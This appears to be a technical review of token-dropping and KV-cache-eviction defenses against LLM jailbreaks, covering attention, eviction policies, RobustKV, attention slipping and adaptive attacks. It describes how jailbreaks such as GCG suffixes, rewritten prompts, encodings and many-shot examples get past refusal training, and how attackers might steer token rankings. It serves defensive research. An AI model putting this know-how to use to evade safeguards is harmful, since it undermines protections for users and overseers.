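# Dropping context tokens as a jailbreak defense, and how adaptive attackers respond

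## How a model uses its prompt, and what a jailbreak changes

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a large language model answer a request that it would normally refuse. One family of defenses deletes or weakens some of the prompt's words in the model's working memory while the model processes the prompt, so that the attack loses its effect. The technique comes from work on efficient inference (running a trained model, as opposed to training it), where engineers discard parts of long prompts to save memory. Whether it makes a good defense depends on how a model uses its prompt.

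### Tokens and attention

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software around it picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete.

Inside the model each token starts out as an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that the model looks up in a table. A stack of layers then revises these vectors, and attention is the step in each layer that lets one token's vector take up information from others. For every token the layer computes three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens so far, and the better the match, the more of that token's value it takes. Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, write the weight that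 token *n* gives to token *i* in this form:

$$\alpha_{n,i} = \frac{\exp\left(q_n \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp\left(q_n \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}\right)}$$

Here *q* is a query, *k* is a key and *d* is the dimension of the key vectors. The formula is the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. The layer multiplies each value vector by its weight, adds the results and passes the sum on. It does this in parallel in several units called heads, each with its own queries, keys and values.

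Because the attention weights sum to one, a higher weight on one token means less for the others. Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Deleting the first token raises the other two weights to about 0.73 and 0.27. So a deletion removes one token's content and also increases the weight of the tokens that remain.

Attention is also causal, which means each token can use information only from itself and the tokens before it.

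### Prefill, generation and the KV cache

*From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, a survey by Li, Wang and Chen (2026), describes the two phases in which a model handles a request. During prefill, the model reads the whole prompt and stores every token's key and value vectors at each layer in the KV cache. During generation, it produces the reply one token at a time. Each new token's query attends to everything in the cache, and the model then adds that token's key and value to it. Without the cache, the model would have to recompute the keys and values of all earlier tokens at every step.

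Caching saves computation but uses memory. A cache takes up 2 × *L* × *H* × *D* × *S* × *b* bytes for *L* layers, *H* key-value heads, vectors of length *D*, *S* tokens and *b* bytes per number. The factor of 2 is there because keys and values are stored separately. A model built like the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 needs roughly 320 KiB per token, so a prompt of about 128,000 tokens needs about 40 GiB. A hundred simultaneous requests of a quarter that length need close to 1 TiB, far more than a single graphics processor holds.

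Eviction deletes a token's entries from the cache so that later tokens can no longer attend to it. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (Chen, Geh and colleagues, 2025) defines an eviction policy as a rule that picks, for each layer, which entries to keep within a fixed budget. The share kept is the retention rate. Many policies rank tokens by an importance score, usually computed from the attention each token receives.

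"Eviction" can also mean deleting the caches of finished requests, which is less harmful. *Rethinking KV Cache Eviction for Agentic LLM Serving* (2026) describes systems that keep these caches for reuse and delete them when space runs short. If a later request needs the missing entries, the system recomputes them, and nothing is lost. The eviction that matters for jailbreaks happens within a running request, and the model continues without the deleted entries.

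Even so, evicting a token after prefill does not remove all of its influence. The tokens that follow it have already attended to it across many layers, so their keys and values contain some information from it. The model can no longer attend to the evicted token directly, but it can still use that information by attending to the later tokens.

### Refusal training

A model trained only to continue text has no particular reason to refuse a harmful request, so developers add refusal training. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic form, in which developers train the model further on a mix of harmful queries paired with refusals and ordinary queries paired with helpful answers. The share of refusals can be small. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues in which about 5% was often enough for the model to respond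 safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

What the model acquires is an association between features of the prompt and refusal, and the association is looser than one would like. Xue and colleagues took harmful training queries and removed only the harmful part, which left innocent requests in similar wording. A version of Llama 3 without safety training refused 3.6% of these. After training on harmful queries alone it refused every one, and when ordinary queries carried four times the weight of the harmful ones it still refused 71%. (The judge here was a search for stock refusal phrases.)

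Models also make the opposite error. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, report that OpenAI's o3 refused a request phrased with apparent bad intent but fully answered a neutrally phrased request for the same information. For GPT-5, OpenAI moved to a reward based on how safe and helpful the output is, rather than on whether the model correctly refused. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three ways of training refusal on three open models. No method met all three of their goals, which were refusal that doesn't depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general capability, and refusal behavior that small edits can still correct.

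Refusal depends on cues in the prompt. If a defense deletes the tokens that carry those cues from the cache, the model may no longer refuse.

### The harmful request and the wrapper text

In *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak attacks and defenses, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) define a jailbreak in terms of a transformation *T*. The attacker uses *T* to turn a prompt that the model would refuse, *P*, into a new prompt, *T*(*P*). The attack succeeds if a human or automatic judge finds that the response to *T*(*P*) fulfils the intent of *P*. The judge compares the response with *P* because *T* may have changed the wording a great deal.

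Most jailbreak prompts combine a harmful request, which states what the attacker wants, with wrapper text added to make the model comply. In *Attention Slipping*, Hu and colleagues call these the "unsafe prototype" and the "jailbreaking context", and they note that the wrapper can come before the request, after it, or on both sides. Under causal attention, wrapper text before the request can change the request's keys and values and also compete with the request for the attention of later tokens. Wrapper text after the request can only compete for attention. Hu and colleagues also added up the attention weights on the request and found that the total shrinks as an attack moves from failure to success, a pattern that eviction defenses try to exploit.

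Xu and colleagues sort attacks into seven types. For present purposes four broad families are enough:

- Optimized text: an algorithm searches for extra tokens, often a suffix that looks like gibberish, that make a compliant answer more probable. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is the standard example.
- Rewritten prompts: a template, a search procedure or a second language model recasts the request in fluent prose. AutoDAN, PAIR and AdvPrompter are attacks of this sort.
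- Encodings: the attacker puts the request into a cipher, or into a language that the model handles poorly.
- In-context examples: the prompt contains invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests.

Encodings fit the two-part picture least well. The request no longer appears in plain words, so it is less obvious which tokens a defense should drop.

### Where a defense can intervene

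Token-dropping defenses delete or reduce the weight of part of the prompt during inference. A defense can remove the wrapper text in the hope that the model will refuse the bare request. It can instead remove the harmful request, in which case the model may follow the wrapper without producing harmful content. Defenses also differ in whether they act on the input text, the token embeddings, or the KV cache after prefill.

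The simplest place to drop tokens is the input text. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) proposed a procedure called erase-and-check in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. The basic version deletes tokens one by one from the end of the prompt, up to a chosen maximum, and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. If the filter flags any of them, the procedure labels the whole prompt harmful. If an attacker has added a suffix no longer than the maximum, one of the shortened versions is exactly the original request, so the procedure catches the attack whenever the filter would have caught the request by itself. With Llama 2 as the filter and a maximum of 20 tokens, the procedure was guaranteed to detect 92% of harmful prompts, and it labelled 97% of safe prompts correctly.

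The guarantee is unusual in this field, but the computation it requires grows quickly. For a suffix, the number of versions to check grows in proportion to the maximum *d*. If the attacker may scatter tokens anywhere in a prompt of *n* tokens, the number grows as *n* to the power *d*. Strictly speaking, erase-and-check is a detector, because it decides whether to accept the prompt and the model never answers a shortened version.

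Other input defenses have worked less consistently. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) audited such defenses on six models and found that every defense built for single-turn attacks did harm in at least one setting. The largest effect in the study was an increase over the undefended baseline.

A defense can instead change the prompt's embeddings and leave its text alone. In *Token Highlighter*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2024) look for the prompt tokens that most push the model towards an opening phrase of agreement, and multiply their embeddings by a number between 0 and 1. They call this soft removal, since it shrinks a token's influence without deleting the token. Setting the number to 0 amounts to hard removal. Citing earlier work, they report that hard removal lowers attack success but noticeably damages the answers to harmless queries. The embeddings are changed before the main pass through the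 layers, so the change affects everything the model computes from those tokens.

The third option comes latest in the process. The main example is RobustKV, which Jiang and colleagues published in 2024 and Ni and Lao (2026) describe in *AnchorKV*. It ranks the cached tokens by the attention they receive and evicts the lowest-ranked, typically 20%, at every head. This should remove the harmful request, because a successful wrapper draws the model's attention to itself. By this stage the model has read the whole prompt, so the cache also contains the indirect traces of the request. Only experiments can show whether those traces are too faint to matter.

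Anyone who can see the input can run erase-and-check in front of a model, but changing embeddings or cache entries requires control of the model's inference. A customer who reaches the model only through a company's interface can't make those changes.

### Attackers and success rates

The usual measure of all this is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a judge counts as answered. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write it for *n* requests with up to *K* attempts at each:

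$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{the judge accepts at least one of the } K \text{ responses to request } i\right]$$

A single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing, because repeated attempts raise the chance of a success. If each attempt succeeds with an independent probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. A 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% after 90 attempts, even if the attack doesn't improve. Nguyen and colleagues tested the effect of repeated attempts by sending Llama 2 fifty harmful requests with no jailbreak. They scored the answers using Qwen3-30B and a published scoring guide. This scoring found no successes when Llama 2 answered each request once, and successes on half of the requests when it answered each one a hundred times.

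An attack success rate (ASR) is also close to meaningless without the name of its judge. Under a forgetting defense, a model that has lost the harmful request may answer some other question instead. Keyword matching, which looks only for refusal phrases, scores that answer as a successful attack, while a judge that checks whether the response answers the request scores it as a failure. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, attacks using little-spoken languages had an ASR of 96.0% under keyword matching and 2.7% under the Qwen3 evaluator, and many of the responses they inspected merely translated the request back into English.

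A success rate also means little unless we know what the attacker could see. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes white-box access, where the attacker knows the model's parameters and can inspect its internal states, from black-box access, where the attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs. Those outputs may include the model's probabilities or just the finished text.

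Adaptive attackers, whatever their level of access, know the defense and design their attacks against the defended model. Security researchers have long assumed such attackers, on the principle that a defense should not depend on keeping its design secret, but evaluations of language models often leave them out. For example, *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tests the robustness of models that serve as judges but leaves defense-aware attacks to future work.

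Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defenses adaptively and reached success rates above 90% against most of them, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for the majority. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports a smaller but still large gap. A guard that nearly stopped a fixed attack failed in about one in three episodes once the attacker adapted. A low attack success rate on a fixed set of old jailbreak prompts should therefore be treated as weak evidence for any defense, including token dropping. An attacker can try to influence which tokens are dropped, because the ranking that decides this is computed from the prompt the attacker writes.

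A low attack success rate is also not enough on its own. As Xu and colleagues point out, a defense that always returned safe-looking but uninformative text could score very well. The case for token dropping therefore depends on three questions. Does dropping tokens stop jailbreaks, or does it sometimes remove the cues the model needs to refuse? Can an attacker who knows how tokens are ranked manipulate the ranking to control which ones are dropped? And how much does dropping tokens harm ordinary users, whose long documents or detailed instructions must stay in the same cache?

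## How inference systems decide which tokens matter

Engineers first ranked tokens by importance to save memory, not to stop jailbreaks. The KV cache for a long prompt can take up tens of gigabytes, and a cache that large also slows the model down, because it reads the whole cache for every token it generates.

Eviction is feasible because attention is very uneven. In *H₂O*, Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2023) found that over 95% of attention weights were negligible in almost every layer of the OPT models they examined, where negligible meant below 1% of the largest weight given by the same token. But the system must choose which entries to evict before it is clear which ones the reply will need, and it can't recover them afterwards.

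Eviction also frees less memory than the retention rate suggests. Serving software usually allocates cache memory in blocks of about 16 tokens, and it can release a block only after evicting every token in it. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *vToken* that 40–60% of the allocated space held nothing useful after token-level eviction.

### Position: recent tokens and attention sinks

The simplest policy keeps the most recent tokens and drops the rest, without scoring any of them. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) showed in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* that this fails badly. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens the model is effectively choosing between at each step, so lower is better. When Llama 2 13B read a book with only the latest 1,024 tokens in its cache, its perplexity was 5,158. With the first four tokens of the text and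 the latest 1,020, its perplexity was 5.40.

The content of those four tokens hardly mattered, since replacing them with line breaks gave 5.60. Xiao and colleagues trace the effect to the softmax function. Attention weights must sum to one, so a head must assign weight even when no token is relevant. The first tokens are visible to all later ones, so the model learns during training to put this spare weight on them. These tokens are the attention sinks. Deleting them removes a large term from the softmax denominator, which raises the weights on all the remaining tokens to levels that never occurred in training.

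StreamingLLM, the policy that Xiao and colleagues built on this finding, keeps the first four tokens and a sliding window of recent ones. It works well for endless text, but it discards everything between those four tokens and the window, however relevant.

Some model designs depend less on attention sinks than others. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) cites work by Qiu and colleagues in which a learned gate inside the attention layer cut the attention on the first token from 47% to under 5%. Qwen3-Next and related models now use such a gate.

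### Accumulated and current attention

H2O, short for Heavy-Hitter Oracle, was an early policy that looked at what the model attends to. Writing $\alpha_{n,i}$ for the weight that token *n* gives to token *i*, as before, the score of token *i* after *t* tokens is the sum of all the attention it has received so far:

$$A_i(t) = \sum_{n=i}^{t} \alpha_{n,i}$$

Each new token adds an entry to the cache. Once the cache is over budget, the policy evicts the entry with the lowest accumulated score, but spares a window of recent tokens that have had no time to build up a score. The older tokens that remain are the "heavy hitters". Zhang and colleagues found that accumulated scores follow a power law, with a few tokens far ahead of the rest, and that masking those few drastically reduced accuracy. They also proved that this greedy choice is close to optimal, assuming that each extra token kept is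 worth less the more tokens the cache already holds.

A running sum favors tokens that have been in the cache for a long time. Suppose one token has received an average weight of 0.02 over 100 steps and another an average of 0.10 over 10 steps. Their sums are 2.0 and 1.0, so H2O would evict the second, although its average weight is five times as high. *Learning how to Forget* (2026) corrects for this by dividing each sum by the number of steps the token has spent in the cache. It also notes that H2O is not widely used despite its good results, because existing implementations are too slow. Modern attention software is fast partly because it never stores the full table of weights. *Taming the Fragility of KV Cache Eviction in LLM Inference* (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2025) estimates that storing the table for a 32,000-token prompt would take about 64 GB in Llama 3.1 8B.

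Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs*, dropped the history altogether. Their policy, TOVA, looks only at the weights given by the current token *t*, averages them over the *H* heads of a layer, and evicts the entry with the lowest average:

$$\text{evict} \;\; \arg\min_i \; \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \alpha^{h}_{t,i}$$

TOVA has no protected window, so it can drop recent tokens too, and Oren and colleagues found that it could drop many of them safely. With an eighth of the full cache, TOVA stayed within 0.4 points of full-cache perplexity on books. On questions about research papers, it needed half the cache to come within one point of the full-cache score. Predicting the next word of a novel evidently requires less of the cache than finding a particular fact, so perplexity figures for eviction policies deserve some caution.

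### Attention from the end of the prompt

H2O and TOVA were designed mainly to thin the cache as the reply grows. In most applications the prompt is far longer than the reply, and Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *SnapKV*, set out to compress the prompt's entries once, just before generation starts. Their method has become the template for much later work:

1. Take the last few tokens of the prompt as an observation window *W*.
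2. For each head *h* and each earlier token *i*, add up the attention that the window gives to that token: $C^{h}_i = \sum_{j \in W} \alpha^{h}_{j,i}$.
3. Pool the scores, which means combining each token's score with those of its neighbors, so that tokens next to a high scorer also tend to survive.
4. In each head, keep the *k* tokens with the highest pooled scores, along with the whole window.

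Pooling is included because information usually spans several tokens. Li and colleagues warn that without it, a model might retrieve only the country code of a phone number and make up the rest. The choice in step 4 is separate for each head, so eviction is often partial, and a token can be evicted from one head but kept in another.

SnapKV relies on the end of the prompt to predict which tokens the reply will attend to. Li and colleagues tested this on long conversations and found that the last 128 tokens of the prompt attended to much the same positions as the reply later did. A long-context model that kept 1,024 prompt entries could find a sentence hidden in a document of up to 140,000 tokens, and did only slightly worse up to 380,000. But the important positions changed when the researchers asked different questions about the same document, so a token's SnapKV score depends on what is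 at the end of the prompt.

### Key size and layer budgets

A score need not involve attention weights at all. Devoto, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple and Effective L₂ Norm-Based Strategy for KV Cache Compression*, noticed that the tokens a model attends to most tend to have short key vectors. Their policy, usually called K-Norm, computes the length of each key,

$$\lVert k_i \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{m} k_{i,m}^2}$$

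and keeps the entries with the smallest values. This is odd at first sight, because a longer key would normally produce larger dot products with a query. The explanation that Devoto and colleagues propose is that short keys put nearly all their length into a few dimensions with which many different queries line up, as happens with attention sinks.

On Llama 2 7B, evicting half the cache this way left perplexity unchanged, and a long-context version of the model kept 99% accuracy at finding a hidden sentence. Keeping the longest keys instead brought accuracy close to zero. The correlation is weak in the first two layers, where the policy evicts nothing by default. K-Norm takes little compute and works with fast attention software, but it fixes each token's score when the token enters the cache, so a later question can't change it.

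Another line of work changes how many tokens each layer may keep. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PyramidKV*, observed that attention spreads widely in the lower layers of a model and settles on a few tokens in the upper ones. They therefore give lower layers more room. If the layers 0 to *m* − 1 share a total budget of $k^{\text{total}}$ entries, the top layer, the bottom layer and any layer *l* receive

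$$k^{m-1} = \frac{k^{\text{total}}}{\beta m}, \qquad k^{0} = \frac{2k^{\text{total}}}{m} - k^{m-1}, \qquad k^{l} = k^{0} - \frac{k^{0}-k^{m-1}}{m-1}\, l$$

where β sets how steep the pyramid is. With 32 layers, an average of 128 entries per layer and the authors' setting of β = 20, the bottom layer gets about 250 entries and the top layer about 6. Every layer also keeps the last eight tokens of the prompt, and within each layer the choice follows SnapKV.

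PyramidKV improves modestly on SnapKV. On LongBench, a collection of long-document tasks, Llama 3 8B scored 41.5 with a full cache. With an average of 64 entries per layer, it scored 34.8 under PyramidKV and 33.1 under SnapKV. Small caches hurt step-by-step reasoning more. *Hold Onto That Thought* (2025) tested PyramidKV on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Llama 3.1 8B solved 79% with a cache of 512 tokens, 38% with 256 and 3% with 128. A model of the same size trained to reason at length solved only 22% with 512, presumably because its longer reasoning also has to fit in the cache.

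### Dropping tokens partway through the layers

All these policies run the whole prompt through every layer before or while they evict tokens. *FastKV* (Jo, Song and colleagues, 2025) also saves computation during prefill by passing only selected tokens beyond a chosen layer.

To choose the layer, they gave Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, an input of 128,000 tokens and listed the 512 most attended tokens at each layer. The lists changed sharply between layers up to about layer 15, then largely agreed. A token dropped at layer 3 may therefore be one that would have been important at layer 20, but a token that scores low at layer 15 will probably score low in later layers too.

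So FastKV processes all tokens up to layer 15 and then computes a single score per token. It works like SnapKV's, except that it averages over heads, because one list of tokens has to serve the whole model from there on:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \text{pool}\Big(\sum_{j \in W} \alpha^{h}_{j,i}\Big)$$

The last eight tokens of the prompt (the window *W*) always pass to the layers above, along with the highest-scoring 20% of tokens. Those layers never compute keys or values for the rest. Each layer separately trims its own cache to a chosen retention rate, so an operator can pass many tokens upward while keeping few in memory. Jo and colleagues report that prefill became up to 1.82 times as fast and generation up to 2.87 times as fast, with accuracy on LongBench within 1% of the full-cache score.

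This removes more of a token's influence than eviction after prefill, which leaves traces of the token at every layer. In FastKV, a dropped token contributes directly to the others only up to layer 15, but the remaining tokens can still carry information from it into later layers.

### Merging, and compressing before the question is known

Some methods merge cache entries instead of evicting them, combining the keys and values of several tokens into one entry. The merged entry keeps an approximation of their content, but the model can no longer attend to one of the tokens without the others. Merging also changes the attention weights. If two tokens with identical keys become one entry, the softmax has one exponential term instead of two, so the pair receives less attention unless the method compensates. *SelKV* (2026) decides whether to merge or drop each token and compensates for the change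 in attention.

Systems also differ in whether they compress before or after the question arrives. Chen and colleagues call compression of a fixed opening text "offline". This text is typically a company's system prompt, which a server processes once and reuses for thousands of users. "Online" compression happens during generation, when the policy can use the question but not the tokens still to come.

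SnapKV does well when the question is at the end of the prompt. If the server compresses a document before the questions arrive, the observation window contains only the document's last lines. *KV²* (2026) addresses this case, in which one compressed cache has to serve many later queries. It quickly estimates which context tokens are most informative and uses them as stand-in queries, though these are still a guess about what people will ask. It then scores all the cache entries by how the stand-in queries use them and evicts the low-scoring entries.

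### When the scores fail

In *Protection Is (Nearly) All You Need* (May 2026), Garcia tested the scoring rules by running seven policies under the same conditions, because published comparisons differ in their set-ups. All heads and layers shared one cache budget. The seven policies were H2O, SnapKV, StreamingLLM, two other attention-based rules (Ada-KV and QUEST), random eviction, and LRU, the standard computing rule of discarding whatever has gone unused the longest.

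All seven policies failed, scoring below 0.064 on six models in F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer that runs from 0 to 1. The models mostly repeated fragments of text. Garcia then reserved 10% of the cache for the start of the prompt and 10% for the end, and let each policy choose which other tokens to keep. The table gives the F1 scores for Qwen2.5 3B on 162 questions, with a cache of 256 tokens for prompts of up to 1,920 tokens. Without eviction, the model scored 0.315.

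| Policy | No protection | 10% protected at each end |
|---|---|---|
| LRU | 0.011 | 0.282 |
| H2O | 0.038 | 0.290 |
| SnapKV | 0.038 | 0.290 |
| StreamingLLM | 0.027 | 0.184 |
| Ada-KV | 0.005 | 0.290 |
| QUEST | 0.008 | 0.290 |
| Random | 0.027 | 0.250 |

Across seven models, protection recovered 69–90% of the full-cache score at this budget. The protected stretches contain the system instruction, the end of the question and the markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. StreamingLLM always keeps the sinks and still collapsed, so keeping them is not enough. In a small pilot on the same Qwen model, the very first token received about 75% of the attention given to the opening stretch of the prompt. The other tokens near the two ends received about 0.4 times the attention they would get under an even spread. An attention score therefore ranks them low, although the model stops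 producing sensible text without them.

Once both ends of the context were protected from eviction, the choice of scoring rule made little difference. Even random eviction reached 0.250, and LRU came within 0.01 of the attention-based rules. On Mistral 7B, which has more independent heads, the attention-based rules beat LRU by 0.011 to 0.021. Selecting tokens separately for each head, as the original methods do, added another 0.03 to 0.04.

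The collapse probably overstates the danger in practice. Garcia's simplified versions pool the ranking over all heads, and the published code for these policies keeps a window of recent tokens, although Garcia found none that protects the first token by its position. Protection also doesn't prevent large losses on very long prompts. In a search through 64,000 tokens with a cache of 4,096, protected LRU reached 40% of the full-cache score and protected H2O only 8%. Still, the experiment makes it hard to credit a policy's good results to its token scoring alone, because protecting the two ends of the prompt accounts for most of the benefit.

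Feng and colleagues found a different weakness. Nearly all eviction policies rely on the assumption that the tokens that matter now will keep mattering. To test this, they had Llama 3.1 8B summarize a government report, kept the half of the cache that scored highest for one recent token, and tracked how much of the total importance that half held as the summary continued. They measured an entry's importance as its attention weight times the size of the vector it would add to the output. The half they kept held 92% of the total importance on average, but 34% at the lowest point.

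Averaging the scores over 32 recent tokens, which is the usual practice, did not help, and the worst case was 33%. The trouble is that an average hides rare but heavy use. If one token out of 32 gives an entry a weight of 0.3 and the others give it nothing, its average is about 0.009, and it loses to an entry that every token attends to at 0.02. Feng and colleagues therefore take the maximum over the observed tokens. They also raise any score that falls below the head's average up to that average, on the grounds that a short window may have missed something:

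$$R_i = \max\Big(\max_{j} I_{j,i},\; \bar{R}\Big), \qquad \bar{R} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{j} I_{j,i}$$

Here $I_{j,i}$ is the importance of entry *i* to recent token *j*, and *n* is the number of entries. In the same experiment, the worst case rose to 61%. The resulting policy, DefensiveKV, lost 4.8% of generation quality with a 20% cache over 18 datasets. A version that also shares the budget between layers lost 2.6%, while the best earlier method lost 11.1%. DefensiveKV guards against scores that mislead by chance, and nobody in these experiments was trying to make them misleading.

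### Selection inside attention

Newer models increasingly have token selection built into attention itself. The best-documented case is DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer that publishes its models. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a small extra component, the "lightning indexer", which compares the current token *t* with every earlier token *s*:

$$I_{t,s} = \sum_{j=1}^{H^I} w_{t,j}\, \text{ReLU}\left(q_{t,j} \cdot k_s\right)$$

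The indexer has its own small queries *q* and keys *k*, and its own number of heads $H^I$. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and the weights *w* depend on the current token. The main attention then uses only the 2,048 entries with the highest index scores.

DeepSeek first trained the indexer to imitate the model's full attention, summed over heads, and then trained the whole model on a further 944 billion tokens with token selection turned on. The model could therefore adapt to reading only part of its context, unlike a model whose eviction policy is added after training. The developers saw no substantial drop in performance from the previous version on short- or long-context tasks.

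This method differs from eviction mainly in that it deletes nothing. The indexer scores all earlier tokens again for each new one, so an entry that the model skips at one step is still available at the next. Because the full cache stays in memory, the method reduces computation but not memory use.

A comparison in *RocketKV* (2025) suggests how much a model gains from choosing cache entries again for each query. Over thirteen long-context tasks, a model with its full cache scored an average of 55.9. When it could read only 256 entries at a time but chose them for each query by exact attention, it averaged 53.7. With SnapKV, which kept only 256 entries, chosen once, it averaged 12.8. Attention identifies what a model needs for the current query much better than it predicts what the model will need later.

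DeepSeek's 2026 models also save memory, by merging tokens in the cache. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), one type of layer combines every few tokens into one cache entry and then selects which entries to read. Another type merges far more tokens into each entry and reads every entry. Both types also keep the most recent tokens in finer detail. According to Hugging Face's introduction to the model, *DeepSeek-V4*, the lighter compression is four to one and the cache is 10% the size of the previous generation's. According to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), the smaller V4-Flash has 21 layers that select 512 entries per query and 20 that read a cache compressed 128 to one. DeepSeek (2026) says that the successor released in September, V4.1-Flash, needs a quarter of the fast memory that the previous generation used for its cache.

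*Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference* (2026) points out that these caches no longer hold a separate entry for each token. In the compressed part of the cache, a defense that evicts individual tokens would have to remove several neighboring tokens together or act before the model merges them.

### What an importance score measures

An attention weight measures how much a token contributes while everything else is in place. The effect of deleting the token is a different quantity, because the other weights then grow to fill the gap. An, Lu and colleagues, in *ReST-KV*, argue that existing policies overlook this redistribution. For a single head the difference is easy to work out. Let *o* be the head's output, and let token *i* have weight $\alpha_i$ and value vector $v_i$. Removing the token and rescaling the other weights so that they again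 sum to one gives a new output *o′*, where

$$o' - o = \frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}\,\left(o - v_i\right)$$

So the damage from deleting a token depends on both its weight and how far its value is from the output. Deleting a token whose value is close to the output can have almost no effect, even if its weight is high. But a token with a weight of 0.75 and a value vector of zero contributes nothing to the output, yet deleting it makes the output four times as large. This helps explain why a meaningless attention sink can be indispensable.

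ReST-KV accordingly removes the entries whose loss changes each layer's output least, and smooths its scores over time and between neighboring tokens. An and colleagues report that it beats the best earlier methods by 2.58% on LongBench and 15.2% on RULER, another long-context benchmark. But an entry that barely affects a layer's output for the queries seen so far may still matter for later ones.

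None of these scores represents what a token means for the task. Chen and colleagues had people mark words in a prompt that should not be evicted, while keeping the total number of evictions the same. The models then followed their instructions better under every policy tested, including the attention-based ones. K-Norm spread its evictions most evenly across the instructions, but performance still dropped considerably because it evicted the wrong tokens within them. A score that can miss the words that carry an instruction can also miss the words that make a request recognizably harmful.

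An importance score measures how much attention an entry received from certain queries up to the moment of scoring or, with K-Norm, a property of the key that tends to correlate with that attention. It doesn't measure whether the token belongs to a fact, a rule or an attack. A defense that evicts low-scoring tokens to stop jailbreaks must therefore also assume that in a successful jailbreak, the harmful request is the part that scores low.

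## Evicting the tokens that a jailbreak pushes out of attention

RobustKV is based on the hypothesis that a jailbreak's wrapper text must draw attention away from the harmful request to get past refusal training, which leaves the request's tokens at the bottom of the attention ranking. RobustKV evicts the lowest-ranked tokens, so the model has to write its reply without the request.

A jailbreak needs the request to have little influence on the first words of the reply, where a refusal would begin, but enough influence later to keep the answer on the right subject. Eviction happens between those two points, so if the hypothesis holds, a wrapper that hides the request well enough to prevent a refusal also causes the request's tokens to be evicted before the model can use them to answer.

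### Attention slipping

Hu and colleagues gave the fall in attention on the request the name "attention slipping", and published measurements of it in July 2025. Suppose the request occupies positions $n_1$ to $n_2$ in a prompt of *n* tokens. For head *h* in layer *l*, they add up the weights that the last prompt token gives to the request:

$$p^{h,l} = \sum_{i=n_1}^{n_2} \alpha^{(l,h)}_{n,i}$$

They calculate this total for the request alone ($p_b$) and again for the request inside a jailbreak prompt ($p_a$). The attention rate is the ratio of the two:

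$$\text{ar}^{h,l} = \frac{p_a^{h,l}}{p_b^{h,l}}$$

If a head gives the bare request half of its attention and the wrapped request only 15%, its attention rate is 0.3.

The main experiment used GCG, which adds an optimized suffix to the request. Hu and colleagues took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set, and ran the search for 2,000 steps with a 60-token suffix on Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma2 9B. The attention rate fell on all four models. On Gemma2 9B, the median over all heads and layers fell from about 0.8 at the start of the search to about 0.3 at the end. The suffix length was fixed, so it can explain the initial drop from 1 to 0.8, but the later drop came from the tokens the search selected.

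Other attacks have no such clear path from failure to success, so Hu and colleagues worked backwards from finished jailbreaks. They used AutoDAN and many-shot jailbreaking, which puts invented exchanges in front of the request. They replaced randomly chosen tokens in the wrapper with the letter x, from none of them up to all of them, and measured attention and attack success at each level. They measured success with HarmBench's classifier, a version of Llama 2 13B trained to recognize harmful answers. The more of the wrapper they left intact, the more attacks succeeded and the lower the attention rate fell. This evidence is weaker than the GCG result, because a string of x's would probably attract less attention than real text even if the text were harmless.

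Hu and colleagues also tested two existing defenses against GCG prompts: Token Highlighter and SmoothLLM, which makes several randomly altered copies of a prompt and combines the model's answers to them. As they strengthened either defense, attack success fell and the attention rate went back up. This correlation fits the hypothesis, but both defenses also damage the wrapper itself, which could stop an attack for other reasons. After these tests, Hu and colleagues built Attention Sharpening, a defense that acts directly on the attention weights.

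### From less attention to a low rank

Request tokens can still rank above suffix tokens after the attention rate falls, because the rate measures the request's total attention, while eviction compares individual tokens. Suppose a 15-token request receives 0.15 of a head's attention and a 60-token suffix receives 0.50, with the rest going to attention sinks and chat markers. The average request token then scores 0.010 and the average suffix token about 0.008. A policy that evicts the lowest-scoring tokens would probably start with the suffix, even though the suffix as a whole receives half the attention.

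So the hypothesis needs separate evidence about ranks. According to Ni and Lao, the RobustKV paper found that in successful jailbreak prompts, the tokens of the harmful request tend to be among the lowest-ranked. Ni and Lao object that this is only an observed pattern, which no known mechanism guarantees. They suspect that some role-play wrappers raise the attention on the request.

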